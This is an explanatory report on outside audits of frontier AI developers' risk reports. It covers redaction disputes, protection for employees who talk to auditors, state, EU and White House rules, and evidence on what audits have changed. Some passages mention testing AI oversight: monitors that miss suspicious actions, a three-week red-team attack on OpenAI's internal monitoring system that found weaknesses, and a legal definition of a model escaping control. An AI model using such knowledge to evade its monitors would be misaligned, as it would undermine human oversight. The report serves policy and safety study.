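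Cotra and Anthropic disagree less than they first appear to. Cotra wants competitors to learn how a company trains its models to behave and how it monitors them, while Anthropic says it wants to stop competitors from learning how to develop models faster. Much of the evidence clearly belongs to one of these two categories. The share of suspicious actions that a monitor misses is mainly safety information, while the division of computing power between training methods is mainly useful to a competitor. Facts that belong to both categories are harder to decide on. For example, evidence that AI is accelerating AI research may also show how to accelerate it.

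In those cases, an auditor can ask what a competitor could do with each passage and offer a less precise version, such as a range in place of a figure. Someone other than the developer should settle any remaining disputes. A small panel bound to secrecy could decide whether a redaction protects a real secret. Under the November terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, so METR could object to a redaction but not block it. METR has called for clearer standards on what a company should disclose to the assessor and to the public.

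Mowshowitz recommends that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted report, an idea he takes from the writer Kelsey Piper. If legislators kept the report secret, they could act on the evidence without competitors seeing it.

### Employees who speak to auditors

Auditors also get evidence by talking to employees, who take a risk by speaking. OpenAI dismissed three researchers it accused of sharing confidential information with METR. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers have also objected to the November agreements because they consider the conditions unacceptable.

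An employee who gives an auditor information may be cooperating or leaking, depending on what the company authorised. A company can fairly complain if staff hand over secrets unrelated to the audit. But an auditor's most useful questions are often ones nobody planned for, so an employee may have to decide on the spot whether an honest answer is permitted. After a company dismisses someone, colleagues are likely to stay silent whenever they are unsure.

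Employees' fear of dismissal can make an auditor much less likely to learn what a company left out of its risk report. Suppose five employees know about an omitted test, and each has an independent 30% chance of mentioning it to the auditor. The chance that at least one mentions it is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If fear of dismissal reduces each person's chance to 5%, the auditor's chance of hearing about the test falls to 23% (1 − 0.95⁵).

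The attestation rule may add to this fear, because Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If only three people at OpenAI know the fact, a request to confirm it helps OpenAI narrow down who talked. Apollo could reduce this danger by looking for documentary proof first, or by asking OpenAI to confirm a batch of statements gathered from many people.

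Companies have less reason to restrict these conversations because telling an auditor something does not make it public. The auditor has already promised confidentiality, and the developer can still redact the report. METR's internal rules also bar its staff from commenting on AI developers based on non-public information, even in general terms. An employee who tells METR too much therefore creates much less risk for the company than one who talks to a journalist or a competitor, although information can also leak or be stolen from auditors.

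A better contract would let any employee answer an auditor's questions on the agreed subject without asking permission, and would bar the company from punishing honest answers. If an employee disclosed something outside that subject, the auditor would have to delete it, and the company could tell the employee where the limit was. Whistleblower laws protect some employees who report wrongdoing, but an auditor also needs to hear from employees who have seen nothing illegal and know that a test went badly.

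## What the law requires

Under a private contract, the developer can negotiate what an auditor sees and publishes. A law can set some of these terms in advance. By December 2026, one American state, Illinois, had passed a law requiring audits of large AI developers. California, New York and the European Union require developers to assess severe risks but leave most outside checking optional. Six companies have also promised the White House to hire auditors, though no law obliges them to.

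| Regime | Who it covers | Outside check | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 53 | The same | None required | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | None required | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
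| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to be those above 10²⁵ operations | The Commission may evaluate a model; a voluntary code adds outside evaluators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | External auditor or evaluator | None | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 |

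### Who and what the Illinois law covers

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. The votes were 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois was the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and that it also requires a yearly audit, which the other two do not.

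The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The count includes later training, such as reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work into stages. However, a model trained efficiently enough to need only 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls below the threshold, regardless of how dangerous it is.

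The act deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

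From January 2028, each large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, responds when a model crosses one, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and handles the risks of its internal use of models. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, which gives an auditor a dated record of any change to a threshold.

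When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send a state agency a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of its models. The legislature did not set any capability thresholds itself.

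### The auditor's standard and independence

The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which contains all of these duties, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements. They can help an auditor check whether a company followed its procedures, but not whether it tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities. Krywko found in September that AI had no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. Unless someone writes one by 2028, the first auditors will largely have to devise their own.

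An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could qualify by hiring a few specialists. A research group such as METR already has specialists but might have to show that it can run a compliance audit. The act doesn't set up a licensing body or require anyone to approve the developer's choice, so a company could hire a weak auditor and hear objections only afterwards.

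A developer can't retain an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still holds the stake it bought in Goodfire in 2025, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic, though it could audit OpenAI. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the findings.

The Illinois safeguards are weaker than those in the Gujarat experiment, which assigned auditors, paid them centrally and used repeat checks. In Illinois the developer chooses the auditor, agrees the fee and can hire someone else the following year. The act doesn't limit how long an auditor can serve, stop it from selling the client other services, or make its staff wait before taking a job with the client. The main safeguard for individuals working on an audit is disclosure. The report has to list them, their conflicts of interest and the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts.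 An assessor discussing a job with the developer could apparently take part if the report mentioned the talks.

### What the Illinois auditor may see

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. Every auditor could therefore compare a company's public wording with its private wording, as METR did with Anthropic's August report.

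The act mentions materials but not models, employees or internal systems. Test logs are probably materials. It is much less clear that an auditor could insist on running a model without its safeguards or on interviewing staff. An auditor who couldn't do either would see less than Brundage and colleagues recommend for AAL-1, the lowest of their four levels. The qualification "reasonably necessary" might help the auditor, who could argue that judging a company's internal controls requires talking to the people who run them.

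Developers can impose security rules to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. They may require the auditor to work on their premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Working on site is a sensible precaution and a small inconvenience for the auditor. A strict limit on notes would do more harm, because an auditor comparing hundreds of claims with their evidence needs a record of which ones failed.

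### What becomes public

The auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied" and explain any material deviation. The report also has to include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, the audit's methods, and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. The lead auditor signs it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings.

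Under the act, a developer can't veto publication, but it can make redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. This redaction right is narrower than the one Anthropic had in November, when it could remove any non-public information.

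The developer first decides what to redact, and state officials may not be able to check those decisions easily. The developer sends the redacted report to the state agency and the attorney general, and if they ask for access to the report, they still get a redacted version. The developer must keep a full copy while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so the attorney general could perhaps obtain it in a lawsuit. The auditor has no stated right to tell the public which redactions affect its conclusions. Mandatory reports would be much more useful if the auditor had that right, as Apollo does at OpenAI.

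The developer is also responsible for the summary, which more people will read than the report. Favourable wording is a particular danger there, although a seriously misleading summary could violate the act's ban on false statements about compliance.

### Penalties and timing in Illinois

Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and members of the public can't sue under the act. A court can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply whether a company skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about risk.

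Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit, their moderate level, costs $1 million or more. The fine for skipping a first audit might therefore be no higher than the cost of a good audit. Bad publicity and the higher limit on fines for later violations are probably stronger deterrents for a company of this size.

According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), most of the act's provisions take effect on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties take effect later. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after January 1, 2028, gets 90 days before the audit duty applies. Developers must retain an auditor every year, but the act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and the 30 days for publication begin only when the developer receives the report. The first public audit may therefore not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

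Developers may eventually be able to follow federal rules instead. The state agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative, but only if it requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter.

### California and New York

Illinois lawmakers copied much of their act from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but neither of those laws requires an annual independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Both require large developers to publish a framework and, for each new model, to summarise their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can meet the disclosure requirement by saying so.

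Both states also require reports of serious safety incidents. California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York allows 72 hours. These reports can give outsiders a second record to compare with a company's risk report. But they cover only harm or danger that the company has recognised as an incident, which usually wouldn't include a test that went badly.

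Legislators in both states had considered requiring audits. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required them every year from 2026. A 2025 draft of SB 53 would have started them in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. An early version of the New York bill also required annual third-party audits. A delay was defensible, because the evaluators available in 2025 could hardly have audited every large developer in depth. But removing the requirement took away a reason to train more evaluators.

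Like the Illinois act, SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California doesn't require anyone outside a company to check its statements, so the state's attorney general will usually depend on an incident or an employee to reveal a false one.

### Employees who report problems

SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't retaliate against them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. It also can't use a contract to prevent such reports. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

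Large developers must also provide an internal channel for reporting problems anonymously, send monthly updates to anyone who reports one, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The Illinois act contains nearly the same rules.

These protections cover reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the authority to investigate. Illinois also covers reports to its own state agency. Neither list includes outside auditors, even the one that Illinois requires the developer to hire. An employee who told the auditor about an omitted test would have to rely on some other law or on the audit contract for protection. This could discourage employees from telling auditors what they most need to know.

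The rules also leave out many people who might know about an omitted test, such as an engineer who scheduled it but has no responsibility for safety. General whistleblower laws may protect that engineer from retaliation for reporting a violation to the government, but an unflattering test result often isn't evidence of a violation. Illinois could fix much of this by adding auditors to the list and protecting any employee who answers their questions honestly.

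### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure, and evaluate it, including by attacking it. The act doesn't require the provider to hire an outside auditor.

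A developer can demonstrate that it complies with the act by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. With two exceptions, the code's chapter on safety and security commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators assess a model in addition to the company's own tests.

The first exception is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. This makes sense for a minor update, since repeating every test would waste scarce expertise. But the developer makes the comparison, and if it has underestimated the new model's abilities, it may wrongly conclude that no external evaluation is needed. The second exception applies if the developer searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find a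 qualified evaluator. It then has to allow for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few evaluators are available, developers could plausibly use this exception often.

Even when no exception applies, the code calls for evaluations of the model, which an outsider can do well without checking the developer's overall conclusion about risk. The developer sends its full model report to the European Commission's AI Office, but the public may get only a summary.

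The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model itself when the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a provider that refuses access.

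The Commission's power to conduct evaluations under the AI Act addresses the main weakness of voluntary audits, because the developer can neither choose nor dismiss the evaluator. The possible fines are also much larger than in Illinois. A company with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined €300 million under the Act, but at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. However, the Act sets no timetable for evaluations, so a developer that gives officials no cause for concern could go years without one.

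### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The companies agreed to four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that these controls work, and so does an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes any problems. Under the accord, the external auditor judges the controls, which is a narrower task than judging whether the company's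 risk report is correct.

The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that month to hire an external auditor, form their internal teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

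The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for setting the standards for the controls under audit, so a company may be tempted to ask its auditor to help write those standards. The auditor would then be checking its own advice. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises this concern about firms that help design the controls they later review, and criticises the accord for not defining who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits.

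The government may leave these details to the industry. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force on the accord, may let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such an organisation could write rules faster than Congress and would have the necessary expertise. But developers would then help write the standards auditors use to judge them, so evaluators and outside scientists would need enough votes to stop developers from weakening those standards.

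### Proposals in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would give more of this work to the federal government, but none had become law by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits could continue.

The proposals differ in how strongly they would bind developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so evaluators would have no mandatory federal benchmark to apply. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would give developers a strong reason to cooperate with evaluators. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. A developer couldn't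 dismiss these evaluators after a harsh finding, but they would be more exposed to political pressure than private auditors are.

### Compliance with a framework or truth of a risk claim

A developer can follow its framework exactly and still be wrong about the risk. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model that scores above 50% on a virology test. Staff run the test with a poor prompt, record 44% and release the model without the extra safeguards. An auditor who checks only compliance will report no deviation, but one who repeats the test with better prompts might get 60%.

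Cotra already finds refutable claims rare, and legal penalties could make them rarer. A developer in Illinois risks a fine if it breaks its own framework, but the act requires the framework only to describe how the company approaches thresholds, not to name a test or a passing score. The developer therefore has a reason to promise as little as possible. For example, it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to "assess biological risks using appropriate methods".

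Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois act as a step from self-reported compliance to independent verification. How much auditors will verify depends on how they read section 10. That section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with its requirements. A literal reading therefore requires the auditor to consider whether the developer's published risk claims are misleading. The provision on federal alternatives supports this broader reading, because it refers to audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks".

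The act can also be read more narrowly. It calls the exercise an audit of compliance and requires a detailed assessment only of internal controls. A developer can choose an auditor who prefers this reading, which makes the audit cheaper and an embarrassing finding less likely.

Under the broader reading, an auditor might call the miscounted survey answer in Anthropic's February report false but immaterial, because correcting it would barely change the conclusion. The August report's "not yet by a factor of 2" is a harder case, because it concerned one of the company's own thresholds. But the act exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, and Anthropic's best estimate was slightly below two.

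That exemption also protects a company that sincerely trusts a weak test. The company shouldn't be fined for every honest mistake, but the public still needs to know that the evidence is weak. The Illinois act only requires an auditor to judge whether the developer followed its framework. To inform the public, the auditor could also give a separate verdict on whether the evidence supports the developer's risk claims.

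## What audits have found and changed

The Illinois audits don't start until 2028, so nobody knows yet what they will achieve. Older laws on online platforms and hiring software have already led to audits, and some AI developers have undergone voluntary reviews. An audit can lead a developer to improve its assessment, for example by correcting a miscount, or to change its conduct, for example by adding a safeguard or delaying a release. Either can happen without the other, since a company can publish a much better report and still release models as before.

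### Platforms that assess their own risks

The closest legal precedent is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which places special duties on very large online platforms and search engines. Under Article 34, a company such as Meta or TikTok must assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year, including risks to public health, civic debate and fundamental rights. Article 35 requires it to reduce them. At least once a year, the company must also select and pay an independent auditor to check whether it complies with the act, including these two articles. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, it must include recommended improvements. The company then publishes the audit report, minus any sensitive information, and an account of what it did about the recommendations.

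Most services have received negative overall opinions, though a single failure can be enough for one. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, 18 of the 19 services in the first round, in 2024, received negative conclusions, and Wikipedia was the only exception. In the second round, 19 of the 21 services that published reports received negative opinions. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* puts the number of duties checked in the first round at 178. A service with an independent 99% chance of passing each of 178 checks would have an 83% chance of failing at least one.

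Auditors found much less fault with the risk assessments themselves. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found negative conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 for only one service, X. Auditors declined to give an opinion on another four services. They mostly checked whether a company had a documented process and had matched its stated risks with countermeasures. Three auditors advised clients to write clearer policies on when a new feature needs an extra risk assessment, but none of the three named a feature that should have had one.

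*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) attributes much of this caution to missing standards. When the accounting firm EY audited Facebook, it used the text of the law as its criteria and added Meta's own definitions where Meta had supplied them. EY's contract ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. A company audited this way helps set the standard it has to meet. For example, the act requires platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's version didn't stay switched on, but EY didn't raise this as a problem.

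Holznagel also found little sign of ambitious product testing. EY, KPMG and Deloitte stated that they gave no assurance about the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms, although recommendation algorithms are among the main sources of the risks. In its Facebook audit, EY also gave no conclusion on 14 provisions because the European Commission was investigating the company and might have evidence that EY had not seen. Holznagel found no basis in the act for withholding conclusions for this reason.

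X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did reach conclusions on duties under investigation. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X had told FTI that a separate assessment of data risks existed, but never produced it. X then declined to follow FTI's recommendations on risk management, partly because the Commission might later interpret the duties differently. For the second round, X hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the matters under investigation. Nothing in the act prevented X from changing auditors, though only one other of the 19 services, AliExpress, did so.

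A Commission official told MLex, a regulatory news service, that auditors had done the first round "diligently" and that many companies were already correcting themselves. The audits also made some internal standards public, such as Facebook's rule that a user posts illegal content "frequently" only from the seventh violation in a year. But the published opinions can't show whether risk assessments improved between the rounds, because the group of services changed and auditors had no fixed standard for a good assessment. They are even weaker evidence about whether the platforms became safer.

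### Hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly audits of some automated hiring tools since July 2023. The auditor calculates how often the tool favours applicants of each sex and race. This is closer to an evaluation than to an audit of a risk assessment, since the employer doesn't write one for the auditor to check. The main result is the impact ratio, which for a tool that selects applicants is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city sets no minimum, but employers must post a summary of the audit.

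For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices the law requires for job applicants.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its own hiring meets that definition. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posted no audit uses no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, or is hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

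The posted audits may also be an unusually favourable sample. Only 9 of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This conflicts less than it seems to with the earlier study, which counted low ratios rather than audits containing them. If a report contains 30 ratios and each has an independent 2.3% chance of being low, about half of such reports will contain at least one low ratio. The quality of the audits was a bigger problem. In 83% of them, the sex or race of some applicants was missing, and some auditors had used randomly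 generated scores instead of real ones.

There is little evidence on whether audits change what companies do. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs because of the law. That change would reduce discrimination only if the people who took over were fairer than the software. Gerchick and colleagues matched 13 audit reports from 2023 with reports from the following year, but the reports lacked version numbers, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a different result meant that the tool had changed.

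### Do AI developers act on outside findings?

The broadest evidence on AI developers comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Casper, Singh and colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports on advanced models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports, they classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could count as a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

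They then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each of the 179 findings, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 findings (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

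The 86% includes flaws that companies fixed quietly or without crediting the outsiders who found them, as well as flaws they did nothing about. The share of findings that led to a fix could therefore be anywhere from 14% upwards. If companies are making many undocumented fixes, the public can't check that they work. The study concerns evaluations, so it can't show whether auditing a risk report improves the report.

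*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes requiring a company to document what it did about each problem and why, and having the outside verifier test the system again, including for new faults that the fix might have caused. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses. The proposal would suit this kind of work, because the same team could repeat its attacks after OpenAI's repairs.

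### What OpenAI changed in its gpt-oss tests

The 2025 review of OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is unusually well documented, because both OpenAI and one of the reviewers published what happened to the reviewers' recommendations. OpenAI had trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see whether a malicious user could make it reach the level that OpenAI's framework calls "High". Outside reviewers then examined the method.

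| Recommendations | Made | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewers, by OpenAI's count | 22 | 11 |
| Those that reviewers marked as highly urgent, by OpenAI's count | 12 | 9 |
| METR's, by OpenAI's count | 17 | 9 |
| METR's, by METR's count | 17 | 8 |
| METR's highly urgent ones, by METR's count | 6 | 5, and 1 partly |

The figures come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and the review summary by METR (2025), and they are slightly inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent, the other reviewers made only five, so at most 11 could be highly urgent. OpenAI may have divided or labelled the recommendations differently.

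Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests but not on this one, so the ProtocolQA result could determine whether a model counted as "High". After the review, OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version of the test because the old one had overstated performance. It also gave the model more practice at finding such mistakes and added a similar test based on unpublished procedures.

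OpenAI declined three recommendations that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. One was to give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best, which OpenAI expected to add little. The others were to stop using ProtocolQA in decisions about the threshold and to compare the model with closed models, counting those models' refusals as failures. OpenAI also didn't fully meet METR's request for clear criteria for "High". It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but didn't share them or explain how it had registered them.

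The review clearly improved the assessment, but there is no public sign that it changed OpenAI's conduct, because OpenAI concluded that the model was below "High" and released it. The adoption rate needs context because OpenAI had asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. At OpenAI's request, METR also removed a reference to differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. Comparing the two would have helped readers see what the review had changed.

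### Corrections in Anthropic's reports

METR's work has also led Anthropic to revise the pilot report's claims about training pressure and to discover an incident it had missed. In May 2026, METR expected Anthropic to fix two errors in how it had reported its staff survey, but not to resolve the objections to relying on staff opinion.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's arguments have become stronger. METR criticized them more harshly in 2026, but they didn't necessarily get weaker. The models had become more capable, so Anthropic needed better evidence to support a similar conclusion, and its assessments could have improved while still falling further short of what was needed.

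### The charge of false reassurance

Some critics think outside checking does more harm than good. The online essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluation organisations move the burden of proof away from AI companies. It calls for caution because experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction and about how to make it safe. A lack of evidence would count against release if a company had to prove that its model was safe, but it counts in the company's favour if outsiders have to show that the model is dangerous.

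An auditor's name can also reassure people who never read the audit. Gerchick and colleagues found that one hiring-software vendor said its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit lacked basic figures. Readers who notice a few respected outside names in a system card may likewise overestimate how much outsiders checked. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* reports that 68% of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards were internal.

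Defenders of audits can reply that published criticism and corrected text are real effects. Without METR, the public wouldn't have known that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and without FTI it would have known less about the gaps in X's risk assessment. Regulators, investors and journalists can use these findings even if the company doesn't change its mind.

The dispute depends partly on what would happen without audits. A weak audit does harm if governments would otherwise make companies prove that their models are safe. But recent experience suggests that the alternative is often no check. When California's legislators dropped the audit requirement from SB 53, they didn't replace it with a duty to prove safety.

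How much a clean audit should reassure readers depends partly on how often the auditor catches bad reports. Suppose that 20% of risk reports are badly wrong and that the auditor never objects to a sound one. If the auditor catches half of the bad reports, a clean audit lowers the chance that a report is badly wrong from 20% to 11%. If it catches only one in ten, the chance falls only to 18%, which is too small a change to make readers feel much safer. Nobody has measured this catch rate for any auditor of AI risk reports.

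### How to measure what audits do

The most direct way to measure the share of errors an auditor catches would be to plant some, as in the test suggested earlier for language models that check wording. An independent body could alter a copy of a risk report and its evidence before the auditor saw them. If it planted 20 errors and the auditor found 14, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. The developer would have to cooperate, and the auditor would need the true version before publishing anything. The estimate would probably be too high, because people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

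New York State's Comptroller used a similar method to audit the agency that enforces New York City's AI hiring law. Auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The Comptroller's work also shows why it helps to have two reviewers check the same material. The city agency found one case of non-compliance in 32 posted bias audits. The Comptroller reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these might turn out to be compliant on closer review, but the gap is too large to treat the agency's review as reliable. The agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

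The overlap between two auditors' findings can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. If one auditor finds 12 real errors in a risk report, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain. The method assumes that each auditor's chance of finding an error is unrelated to the other's. Auditors with similar training will probably find more of the same errors, making the estimate too low, which is another reason to choose the second auditor from a different profession.

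Neither method can show whether audits change conduct. To measure that, researchers need to compare outcomes before and after audits begin, preferably with a group of companies that aren't audited. The Gujarat experiment did this by measuring the factories' pollution separately from the accuracy of the auditors' reports. For AI, suppose that in the year before audits start, both audited developers and other developers leave 40% of known monitoring flaws unrepaired after three months. If that share falls to 20% at audited developers and 30% at the others in the following year, researchers can credit the audits with at most about 10 points of the 20-point drop.

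Illinois could provide a comparison between audited and unaudited developers in 2028, because those with revenue below $500 million won't need an audit. There will be few companies in either group, and the smaller ones may differ in other ways, so any estimate of the audits' effect will be rough. The number of reported incidents could rise after audits begin simply because auditors uncover more of them, so researchers would do better to have an outside team attack each company's safeguards in the same way every year and record how often it succeeds.
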